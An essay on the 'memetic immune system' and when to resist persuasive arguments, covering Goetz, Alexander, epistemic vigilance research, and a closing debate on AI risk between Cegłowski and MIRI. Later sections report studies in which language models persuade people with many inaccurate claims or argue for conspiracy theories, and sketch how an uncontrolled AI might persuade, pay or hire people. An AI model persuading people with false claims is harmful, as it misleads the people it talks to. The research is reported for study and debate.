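# The memetic immune system: when to resist a persuasive idea

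## What is a memetic immune system, and how can reasoning weaken it?

A memetic immune system consists of the habits, norms and blind spots that stop people from adopting a harmful idea or acting on it. The term comes from the rationalist community, a loose, mostly online network of people who study common reasoning errors and try to correct their own. Much of the community's writing has appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009, and on Slate Star Codex, a blog the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote from 2013 to 2020. Phil Goetz, a LessWrong contributor, set out the idea in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009). Alexander's essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" (2013) defends the related habit of ignoring arguments one cannot judge. LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Memetic Immune System*, defines the term only by quoting Goetz,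 so its meaning depends heavily on his post and the long discussion under it.

### Memes and viruses

A meme is an idea or practice that spreads as people copy it from one another. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that ideas undergo a kind of natural selection, in which they vary, people pass some of them on, and the rest die out. A meme can spread this way without benefiting the people who carry it. The philosopher R. S. Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, cites Dawkins's example of celibacy, an ideal that makes the people who practise it less likely to have descendants.

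Dawkins later compared some ideas, especially religious ones, to viruses in *Viruses of the Mind* (1993). Evolution has shaped children to absorb language and culture quickly, and he argued that this makes it hard for them to shut out harmful material. He likened them to "immune-deficient patients", open to infections that an adult might shake off.

Critics have disputed both the claim that ideas are copied from mind to mind and the comparison with infection. The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2017), in *The Function of Reason*, agreed with Dawkins that a practice succeeds by promoting its own spread, whether or not it helps the population, but argued that people rarely copy what others tell them. Someone who picks up a friend's apple pie recipe works out their own way of making the pie, and listeners treat ideas the same way. Percival objected that Dawkins had played down truth and logic, which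 also help an idea to spread; scientific theories last longer and spread more accurately than the religious doctrines Dawkins had in mind. If Percival is right, an idea's persuasiveness is some evidence that it is true, and a habit of resisting persuasive ideas will keep out true ones too.

### Goetz's argument

Goetz began with *The Year of Living Biblically*, in which the journalist A. J. Jacobs describes trying to obey every commandment in the Bible for a year. Many turned out to be impossible, illegal or embarrassing, such as wearing tassels, stoning adulterers, and refusing fruit from trees less than five years old. Goetz found it odd that hardly any of the third to a half of Americans who call the Bible the word of God seem troubled by such commandments.

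Goetz proposed that people who grow up in a religion learn to live with its awkward parts. They partition them off, explain them away or forget them, and the community tacitly agrees on which parts its members may ignore. New converts haven't learned to do this. Goetz remembered missionaries' stories about converts in remote places who read the Bible for the first time and then refused to learn from female missionaries, or decided that everyone in the village had to confess every sin against everyone else. The missionaries' audience laughed, although the converts had only taken the text literally.

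Goetz generalized from this that all cultures carry dangerous memes, and that a culture that lives with one for long enough develops "antibodies", attitudes and practices that keep people from acting on it. Europe has had nearly two thousand years to do this with Christianity. Goetz suspected that antibodies arise through selection, with less zealous people faring better over the generations. The antibodies need not make sense, and often do not. A commenter on the post gave a similar example from an essay by Douglas Adams, in which Balinese rice farmers' reasons for planting here or there may be nonsense about the moon and the chickens, but their customs produce good harvests.

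This is where reasoning comes in. A person who has learned to prize consistency will go looking for places where beliefs and conduct fail to match, and a blind spot is exactly such a place. The person may then remove the blind spot and keep the dangerous belief, which nothing now holds in check. Goetz called the resulting condition memetic immune disorder, and used it to explain why intelligent people sometimes do things more stupid than stupid people could manage. (Goetz also applied it, more speculatively, to the Western education of many Islamist terrorists.)

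A later LessWrong post, *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017), restates the danger as an inference. If someone believes P, and reasoning convinces them that P implies Q, they now have to believe Q too. If P came from a bad meme, Q may be appalling. For example, P could be "every command in this book binds me" and Q could be "I should help to stone adulterers".

However, people can also reason in the other direction, from doubting Q to doubting P. Anyone who is sure that P implies Q must consider Q at least as probable as P. A believer who gave P a probability of 90% and Q a probability of 1% must therefore change at least one of those numbers, but logic does not determine which. The zealous convert becomes more confident in Q, while a reader who loses faith over the stoning passages becomes less confident in P. Goetz's argument therefore depends on a further premise, that people often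 hold the dangerous belief more firmly than their objection to its consequences. Goetz claimed only that removing one false belief does not guarantee better reasoning overall, which is surely true. One commenter asked how often the bad outcome happens and guessed that reasoning does more good than harm, but the post has no figures on this.

### Are converts and believers good evidence?

A commenter in Goetz's thread observed that changing religion late in life takes a good deal of zeal, so people who choose to convert may be unusually devout whether or not they lack cultural protection. Adults who join a religion without much choice, say on marriage or at a ruler's command, would help distinguish the two explanations, because Goetz's theory predicts literal-minded zeal in them too and self-selection does not. Goetz gave no such cases. Another commenter named two adult converts who did not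 become literalists, Augustine of Hippo and the geneticist Francis Collins. Two counterexamples cannot refute a claim about converts in general, but Goetz gave no data to support it either, and the missionaries' tales are poor evidence because, as someone else in the thread said, they could make good stories without being representative.

The Jacobs example has a different weakness because religious traditions give reasons for not following some commandments. One commenter explained that Orthodox Jewish tradition permits stoning only while the Temple stands, under conditions that are almost impossible to meet, and applies the rule about young fruit trees strictly only in Israel. Another pointed out that in Catholic teaching the death and resurrection of Jesus released believers from Old Testament law. A believer who starts to reason about the commandments will encounter these reasons and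 may find in them grounds for not stoning adulterers. Goetz's account does fit believers who ignore the commandments without having learned why. It also fits the selective use of scripture. A reply in the thread noted that Christians still quote Old Testament commands when they want to, and that the Catholic Church enforced the ban on lending at interest for centuries.

### The equality example

Goetz thought that dangerous memes could also come from outside religion. One example is the strong American norm that all people are equal. At the founding, Goetz wrote, blind spots offset this belief so completely that it did not lead Americans to free the slaves, or to give the vote to women or to men without property. In the theory's terms, equality is the dangerous meme and the blind spot is the antibody.

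That should give a sympathetic reader pause, because the blind spot protected slavery. Abolitionists who insisted that "all men" included the enslaved followed a dormant belief to its conclusion, just as Goetz describes. By the definition they had a memetic immune disorder, yet they were right. Equality was dangerous to slaveholders and to the social order of the time, but the blind spot harmed the people it left in bondage. I think this is the most serious problem with the theory, which explains how a culture keeps an idea inert but not whether it should.

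A commenter gave a present-day example. This person avoided meat and expected that people would one day rank factory farming with war and slavery, but admitted to a blind spot about eggs and milk and a larger one about other people's meals. The commenter wrote that functioning in society would be impossible without the larger one. That blind spot may well prevent conflict over meals, but it does nothing for the animals, if the commenter is right about them.

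A culture can also develop protections other than blind spots. Another reply in Goetz's thread argued that if a culture holds its creed fixed, selection will favour people who learn not to notice what the creed demands. Insisting that people do what they profess will instead make selection work against the dangerous memes themselves, and reasoning will become safer for everyone.

### Antibodies or ordinary compartmentalization?

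Several commenters thought a simpler concept would do: compartmentalization, which means holding a belief without letting it affect one's other beliefs or actions. One described rationality as a failure of compartmentalization, an attempt to take everything one hears seriously. Another gave the founders of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization, as an example of people who had acted on sentiments that most others only voice.

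Goetz's own best example suggests the same thing. At a talk by one of the Dalai Lama's assistants, audience members asked what followed from the speaker's belief that life and the universe are inherently undesirable. The speaker had great difficulty answering, and Goetz thought the trouble lay in the very idea of applying a belief from one context to another. The speaker seemed to hold knowledge in separate units, each with its own story and use. Goetz called this a possible case of extreme cultural immunity. A commenter replied that the speaker was simply normal, because people fail to draw almost all the inferences open to them, and that it is a mistake to single out a few of these ordinary failures as antibodies.

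Goetz largely conceded the point, saying that "antibodies" was a vague metaphor for anything that blocks or sidetracks a dangerous chain of reasoning. He meant it to suggest that memes and defences evolve together, not to describe the exact mechanism. But the mechanism matters. If a culture has developed a blind spot against a particular harmful idea, the blind spot is some evidence about the idea, and a person should hesitate before removing it. If people routinely fail to connect their beliefs, harmless and excellent ideas go unused alongside the harmful ones, and the missing connection is no evidence about any of them. Flat-earthers look like an example of the second case. According to UnHerd's article on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, even vocal believers in a flat Earth keep the belief apart from the rest of their lives, and it is hard to see how a culture would have evolved a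 defence against that belief in particular. The vagueness of the metaphor has also put off some rationalists. One LessWrong commenter admitted to never having absorbed the concept as a useful one, and asked for a description that used the term in a sentence.

### Epistemic vigilance

Goetz was writing about ideas that people already hold. Psychologists have much better evidence about an earlier stage, when people decide whether to believe what they hear. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argued that humans have several mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, so if listeners believed everything, they would lose by listening, and communication as we know it could hardly have lasted. Some of the mechanisms assess whether the speaker is competent and means well. Others check the content against the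 beliefs that come to mind as the listener interprets it.

Experiments with young children are evidence against Dawkins's picture of the defenceless child. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which 16-month-olds noticed when someone misused a familiar word, two-year-olds tried to correct statements they thought false, and three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before. By four, children could predict that a dishonest informant would give false information.

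It is also evidence against the theory that people believe first and check later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert showed participants sentences supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and after each one signalled whether it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. But it makes no difference to anyone whether a Monishna is a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

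Adults judge the truth of news fairly well and lean towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers had found false. Participants rated true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference that appeared in 298 of the 303 results. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. This lean towards doubt was less consistent, appearing in 203 of the 303 results, and it depended on politics. People doubted news that went against their own side but showed no clear lean on news that suited it. Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, likewise argues that vigilance leads people to reject messages that clash with what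 they already believe.

So the common worry that people will believe anything looks wrong, at least for headlines that an experimenter has asked them to judge. An elaborate argument that readers can't fault is a harder test. A *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* on the blog Traditions of Conflict accepts that writers have exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts Mercier's further claim that deception is rare and seldom works.

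Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning, which Sperber and colleagues summarize, gives Goetz further support. On this theory, people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate others' attempts to persuade them, so they are good at finding support for what they already believe. This does little harm among people who disagree, since each side checks the other, but among people who agree it tends to harden their views, sometimes to the point of fanaticism. A believer with two incompatible probabilities who reasons alone, or only with fellow believers, is therefore likely to defend P and accept Q. A meta-analysis of 31 American studies, which the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* summarizes, found that people with stronger analytical skills were better at telling true news from false but also showed more partisan bias.

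These experiments all concern individuals judging the messages in front of them, so they don't address cultural blind spots. Sperber and colleagues do discuss culture, though they call several of their assumptions rather speculative. They argue that vigilance works poorly at that scale because people seldom notice that a thousand believers may all depend on one source. They also suggest that people often go along with their group's accepted views without any firm commitment to their truth, and that most religious beliefs are only half understood. When a doctrine conflicts with everything else believers know, they say, believers leave its proper meaning to the authorities. Such a churchgoer needs no defense against the commandment to stone adulterers, having never taken it as an instruction. The missionaries' converts had no such habit of deference and would have read it as one. On this account,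 a doctrine that the community had left vague becomes risky when somebody works out a definite meaning for it, because a vague doctrine does not require anyone to do anything in particular.

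## When is it sensible to ignore an argument you cannot refute?

A vague belief is harmless partly because nobody works out its implications. In *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010), the LessWrong contributor Will Newsome urged people to work out the implications of all their beliefs. Newsome pictured a person's beliefs as a connected web, so taking an idea seriously means changing one belief and then updating every other belief the change affects, including beliefs about what to do.

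Someone who meets a new idea should check it against what they already believe and revise whatever conflicts. If they have never thought about the subject, they should sketch it roughly and ask how it changes what they thought they knew. They should also work out what would follow if the idea were true and if it were false. Newsome's best example was losing one's religion, after which a person has to rethink many other things.

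Newsome did warn that brains are fragile and that some ideas spread through the web like viruses, so people sometimes do better to leave an idea alone. Newsome later disowned the whole post in a note at the top. One commenter went further and argued that human thought has compartments for the same reason warships do, to limit the spread of damage. The commenter's example was Darwin's Black Box. *Darwin's Black Box*, written by a biochemist, argued that gradual evolution could not explain the molecular machinery of life. The commenter thought the biochemist would have avoided a gross professional error if he had kept his faith apart from his work. Someone replied that compartments are a bad idea on a ship whose crew never mends the small holes. LessWrong's current definition of taking ideas seriously includes a similar caveat, that the habit can leave people vulnerable to convincing but wrong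 arguments if they can't evaluate them properly.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) is about that vulnerability. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they accept a conclusion once given a valid argument for it. The friend thought much of the point of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, was to find or create such people. Alexander nodded, but a few hours later he decided this would be a terrible idea.

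His reason was an experience with pseudohistory. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the chronology of the ancient Near East, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so dumb. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again, and so on for several more rounds. He finally stopped switching sides after reading other crackpots. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories excluded one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization and a meteor's tsunamis all at once. All four accounts had convinced him, though at least three had to be false.

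Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years becoming an expert, so he accepted the views of archaeology professors. If someone offers him a good argument that historians are completely wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and then refuse to change his mind. He called this epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychologists' term for giving up when repeated efforts have failed.

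He thought responsible doctors behave in much the same way. He had heard someone complain both that doctors ignore the most exciting new studies and that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Because so many studies are wrong, doctors wait until a finding has survived repeated studies and meta-analyses, and they rely on institutions to sift the results for them.

Alexander still trusts his own reasoning, except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he wrote that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time. An uneducated person whom any politician or swindler could out-argue does well to reject every belief that sounds weird. However, Alexander noticed that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles, so people there who follow this habit will keep believing in astrology.

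He also admitted that somebody has to question the consensus. People who never develop this helplessness are more likely to become homeopaths or Velikovskians, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it. The 2013 version includes an example that troubled him. *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book attacking mainstream dietary advice, made a strong case that the medical establishment could be very wrong, and he had no good way to decide whether its author was another Velikovsky. This example is harder for his rule because the book challenged the same institutions he wanted to defer to. He left the passage out when he reposted the essay on Slate Star Codex in June 2019 as *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

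### Blocking the belief or blocking the action

Goetz's antibodies stop people from acting on a belief they already hold, while Alexander's helplessness stops them from acquiring the belief. A churchgoer who accepts the whole Bible but never thinks about the stoning passages has Goetz's protection, and someone who hears a brilliant case for stoning and dismisses it has Alexander's. Neither protection can replace the other, because declining new arguments will not help a person who absorbed a harmful idea in childhood, and a blind spot about an old doctrine will not stop anyone from adopting a new one after reading a clever book.

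Alexander did not separate rejecting an argument from accepting it without acting on it. Above the 2013 version he wrote that he was probably just approaching compartmentalization from a different angle. He also praised smart people for not living by certain arguments he had never heard anyone refute, such as Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which we may well be living in a computer simulation. Some of those people may think the argument fails somewhere, and others may half accept it and carry on as before. His defence from probability theory, made in a brief aside, covers only those who decline to believe the argument.

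### What a convincing argument is worth

The aside is that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, convincingness is no evidence either way and he should stick with his prior, the probability he gave the claim before hearing the argument. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

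The evidence here is only that the reader finds the argument convincing. Its likelihood ratio is the chance that the reader would be convinced if the claim were true, divided by the chance if it were false. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The table shows the probability that readers of differing judgment should assign to the claim after being convinced.

| True claims that convince | False claims that convince | Likelihood ratio | Probability after being convinced |
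|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | about 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | about 8% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | about 48% |

Only about 3% of the claims accepted by the reader in the second row are true, even though this reader is three times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. Among 10,000 claims of this kind, only 100 are true, and the reader accepts 90 of those along with 2,970 of the 9,900 false ones. The reader in the last row accepts only one false claim in a hundred, and even they should consider a claim they accept slightly more likely to be false than true. People can easily overrate their own vetting. A reader who believes they are in the last row but actually accepts 10% of false claims will put the probability that an accepted claim is true at 48% when it should be 8%.

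So Alexander was right to keep his prior but wrong to refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person might be right. An uninformative argument leaves a 1% claim at 1% rather than reducing it to zero. No later evidence could persuade someone who starts at zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A 1% chance can also be enough to act on, as when homeowners insure against fires they think are much less likely than that. Alexander may have been exaggerating for effect, since he was glad that other people keep questioning the consensus.

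Bayes' theorem doesn't supply the prior either. Alexander took his prior from professors, which works well for Bronze Age history. A law student commenting on the repost described a case where this would have worked badly. While researching the history of eugenics, the student found that almost everyone involved, from the Supreme Court down, had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. It was right to resist the argument for sterilization, but anyone who deferred to respectable opinion would have accepted it.

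### Can people learn to judge better?

Many of Alexander's readers replied that he had given up too soon. In the LessWrong thread on *Epistemic learned helplessness*, one commenter distinguished understanding an argument from being unable to counter it. They said they can't help believing a valid argument they understand, but that accepting whatever they can't counter would leave them open to all kinds of manipulation. Another commenter objected that Alexander told people their argument "makes complete sense" when he knew he couldn't tell whether it did. Someone answered that this was perhaps just a polite way to end the conversation.

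The distinction is a good one, but it may be hard to apply, since Alexander seems to have thought he understood Velikovsky each time he changed his mind. Chris Hallquist, commenting on the original essay, suggested something easier to check. Few arguments work by pure logic, so believing one person's argument usually means trusting them to have the facts right and to have left out nothing important. A reader who follows every step of *Ages in Chaos* may still not know what Velikovsky omitted.

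Another commenter there, celandine13, had got over the same fear of reading things that might delude her. She recommended reading an encyclopedia entry and one scholarly paper on any weird claim that would matter if true, then more papers and a few experts if still unsure. She could not follow all of a biomedical paper, but she could see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000 and whether a claim depended on five separate hypotheses. She had also caught a fitness author making arithmetic errors. Checks like these move a reader down the table because false claims fail them more often than true ones. Someone replied that they knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as self-aware and confident but thought global warming was a hoax.

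In Hallquist's experience, it eventually becomes clear who is right in long disputes, such as the one between evolution and creationism. Alexander answered that this dispute is unusual. He had never been at risk of taking creationism seriously, and biologists have gone to great trouble to rebut creationists point by point. Historians rarely do this for pseudohistorians, and he had never found a mainstream nutritionist who really engaged with the advocates of paleo diets. If Alexander is right, experts often provide the least help in the fields where amateurs most need it.

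There is also reason to expect good arguments for bad theories. One LessWrong commenter noticed that in nearly every controversy the unorthodox side seemed to argue better. Others explained this as a selection effect: people who hold an unpopular view for bad reasons mostly give it up, or nobody hears of them, so the unorthodox views still in circulation tend to have impressive arguments behind them. Meanwhile, most people who hold the orthodox view have never looked up the evidence for it. A commenter who accepted plate tectonics expected to lose a debate with someone who believes that the Earth is shrinking, because the shrinking-Earth theorist will have studied the other side's evidence. One should expect that loss whichever theory is true, so it is hardly evidence. Another commenter pointed out that people with a reputation for being easily persuaded have a further problem, because they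 attract unsavoury characters.

Alexander's friend may also have misdescribed CFAR. A commenter defended it, writing that it teaches people to filter good ideas from bad, partly by asking what incentives a skilled arguer has, and plainly does not train them to believe the best verbal argument they hear. An unconvinced critic wrote that being moved to action by ideas is gullibility rather than a skill, and that CFAR risked selecting for people who add 2+2+2 and get 666.

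On that view, Alexander's advice amounts to "don't be gullible", which hardly anyone disputes. But gullible people rarely know they are gullible, and Alexander found a way to check, which is to read the best advocates of several incompatible theories in a field. Readers who find all of them convincing learn that their sense of conviction is very weak evidence in that field, even if they don't know which theory is true.

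### Practising where experts agree

Ten years after the essay, in *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism* (2023), Alexander argued that people should also practise evaluating arguments. He was answering Chris Kavanagh, an academic and podcaster who had mocked him for writing 25,000 words on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people promoted as a Covid-19 treatment. Alexander took Kavanagh to mean that even weighing the evidence for such claims is a mistake, and compared this view to fideism, the doctrine that people should come to believe in God through faith, not reasoning.

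He also described how, as a teenager, he believed Graham Hancock's books about a lost civilization. He learned to scuba dive and saw the supposed underwater pyramids. The sceptics he consulted called believers stupid or racist and never explained the pyramids. It took him about five years to stop believing the books. Disagreement among the crackpots helped again, since the Atlantis books variously placed Atlantis in the Atlantic, the Pacific or Antarctica. This time studying the subject also helped, because he learned enough geology to see how natural processes can make rocks look artificial.

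Alexander argues that people should practise judging evidence because everyone eventually has to form an opinion without clear guidance. He had recently needed a view on whether premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe premenstrual condition, is specific to certain cultures. An article in *Slate* cited about five studies in favour, one in *Vox* cited about five against, and each accused the other side of repeating old sexist errors, so the advice to "trust the experts" was no help. People can practise on questions where experts firmly agree, such as ivermectin, by working through the evidence and comparing their answer with the experts' to find out where they went wrong.

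This is consistent with the earlier essay, in which Alexander said that people should learn to take ideas seriously only after they have learned to tell which ideas are correct. Practice on settled questions is also one of the few ways to estimate the percentages in the table, because people can count their mistakes only where they know the answers. But an answer is easier to reach when you already know it. Alexander had privately made up his mind about ivermectin before he wrote his first post on it, so his agreement with the experts is weak evidence of how he would do on an open question.

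### Does the truth persuade better?

Alexander's only evidence that false arguments convince as well as true ones was his own experience. Researchers have since tested something close to this with AI chatbots, which will argue either side of a question on request. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers randomly gave each model one of eight persuasive strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

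The same instruction made the models less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an older GPT-4o, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, though. Another model, told to make up information, made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models persuaded people by making many claims, and the more they made, the more of them were wrong.

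*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI beat them by another 4.6. It beat professional fundraising canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap, but the gap vanished only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

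Listeners could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. The AI's effect did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

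These experiments support Alexander's worry about being out-argued, and extend it to almost anyone who debates a chatbot in text. They don't quite test his premise, because they measured agreement with policies, which aren't true or false in the way a date in ancient history is. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In an experiment with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. Chance could easily explain the difference in size between these effects. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly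 stronger. But large changes were more common among people who heard the case against the theory, 16% of whom moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

People do better when they know something about the subject. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to two-option quiz questions while a persuader steered them towards the right or the wrong answer. When the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the quiz-takers chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. With human persuaders, whom the researchers also paid for success, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. These percentages include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so they overstate how well the quiz-takers judged the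 arguments. Even at face value, they give likelihood ratios of only about 1.9 and 2.4, which would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to roughly 2%.

Costello and colleagues did give the truth an advantage by restricting the speaker. When they told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against them. The listeners were presumably no better at spotting falsehoods than before. This suggests a better reason than prestige for Alexander's deference to professors. An archaeologist who invents evidence has to get it past colleagues who know the material, while Velikovsky only had to convince readers who didn't. In a field where colleagues don't check one another's work, a professor's argument deserves little more trust than anyone else's.

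## Should arguments about AI risk set off these defences?

AI risk here means the claim that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Rationalists have disagreed about whether to resist this claim for as long as they have discussed memetic immunity. In the 2009 thread under *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, one commenter praised the Singularity Institute's founders. Someone replied that plenty of people want to save the world, and that the institute seemed weird because its plan resembled "bizarre sci-fi fantasies". Another commenter granted that the idea might sound kooky, but argued that people who really cared would look into its pedigree, while people who wanted an excuse would stop at "kooky".

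The dispute became sharper in 2010. Newsome had listed the technological Singularity, a transformation of the world by machines smarter than people, among the ideas that deserved more serious attention. The commenter who compared compartments in the mind to those in warships replied that the Singularity was a mistaken idea, and immensely harmful unless people compartmentalized it. In another LessWrong thread, a commenter called it a parasite meme that honest people spread with good intentions, and feared that it would turn lovers of technology against technical progress. The commenter also asked what observation would count against the idea. Someone replied with a list that included evidence that the human brain is already close to the physical limits of computation, and evidence that nobody can copy a mind effectively.

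Both critics assumed the idea was false. If it is true, the harm comes from compartmentalizing it, because people who accept the warning will do nothing about it.

### Cegłowski's case for resistance

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made the fullest case for resistance in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), after the Nick Bostrom book he was attacking. In Cegłowski's summary, which is fair, Bostrom argues that minds are physical, that much smarter minds than ours are possible, and that computers still have room to improve. An electronic mind would work far faster than a brain and, whatever its goals, would want to improve itself. Once it reached human ability, it could redesign itself in rapid cycles until it far surpassed people. Unless its designers had given it something like human values, it might destroy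 humanity in pursuit of some other goal.

Cegłowski then explained why he distrusted his own reaction to such arguments. In his twenties he used to drive home at night through the Vermont forest, listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. He would arrive terrified, or pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Scenarios about AI gave him the same feeling, and he was delighted to find Alexander's essay on epistemic learned helplessness, though Alexander himself takes AI risk seriously. Many believers in superintelligence were "freakishly smart" and could out-argue him, but he wondered whether very smart people were just unusually vulnerable to this idea and unusually good at spreading it.

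He asked his listeners to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. A listener who takes the inside view judges the claim by the arguments for it, asks how the visitors know about the UFO, and after an hour finds their case airtight. A listener who takes the outside view judges it by the record of similar claims and of the people who make them. These visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so they are probably a cult. They will also have a brilliant argument for ignoring that suspicion, but that argument is also part of the inside view.

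Cegłowski criticised the case for AI risk on both the inside and the outside view. On the inside view, he objected that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can increase without limit. He argued that greater intelligence does not guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier and the Australian army lost its war against the emus. He also thought a brilliant machine might have no wish to conquer anything, and gave the example of his smartest roommate, who had spent his time playing World of Warcraft. The AI that worked in 2016 consisted of fairly simple networks trained on huge amounts of data, so he saw no obvious part for the machine to keep improving. Finally, he argued that intelligence depends on a whole civilization, since chip designers stranded on an island could not build chips.

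Cegłowski's outside-view objections concerned the believers. He said they described stakes so large that even a tiny probability could justify almost anything. Their AI resembled God, or the Devil if the programmers made a mistake, and they felt that they had to act at once and needed money. He counted four ways in which superintelligence was supposed to provide immortality. He thought the belief encouraged rich men in the technology industry to see themselves as heroes and to manipulate everyone else, and distracted them from surveillance and other harms of existing AI. He also compared AI risk to string theory, because it was fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment" with the technology of the time.

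The promise of immortality gives people a motive to believe in superintelligence whether or not it is coming, so the number of believers is weaker evidence than it looks. The complaint about self-appointed heroes concerns the effects of the belief, which could be bad even if the belief is true. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry's claims, makes a similar complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that the campaign against AI doom mainly made AI companies far more powerful than they deserved to be, but he still wants society to work much harder on AI safety.

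Alongside his arguments, Cegłowski told a story about a joke-telling robot that improves itself over a weekend until it is so funny that everyone who talks to it dies laughing. He acknowledged that the story was a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" his listeners against Bostrom's argument. In Goetz's terms, he was deliberately trying to create an antibody. But the joke would be just as funny if Bostrom were right, so finding it funny isn't evidence either way.

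His opening example shows what better reassurance would look like. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, so they did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. A critic on LessWrong pointed out that the physicists had not simply mocked the idea. Cegłowski attributed their confidence to a fairly good understanding of the laws of nuclear reactions. He thought the science of the mind was still at the stage of alchemy. If so, nobody could do the equivalent calculation for AI, whether to raise the alarm or to dismiss it.

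### MIRI's reply

The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Cegłowski point by point in 2017, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. It argued that an AI without a body could still send emails, trade shares and hire people, and that people are much easier to persuade or pay than cats. Chatbots have since been more persuasive than elite debaters in text, which supports MIRI on this point. MIRI also argued that a complex mind need not have complex goals, since a corporation can pursue the simple goal of profit through very complicated plans. It agreed that designers could perhaps build an AI as unambitious as the roommate, but said that somebody would first have to work out how.

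MIRI's general answer was that a good argument makes surface cues redundant. Suppose two people both look like cranks, but one gives good reasons for expecting human-level AI within a century and the other gives bad reasons for expecting UFOs in Greenland. A listener who has heard their reasons need not care much how they looked. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers on those grounds would have lost, because the question was about physics and engineering. MIRI replied similarly to the comparison with religion. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and people have to look at arguments and results to tell them apart.

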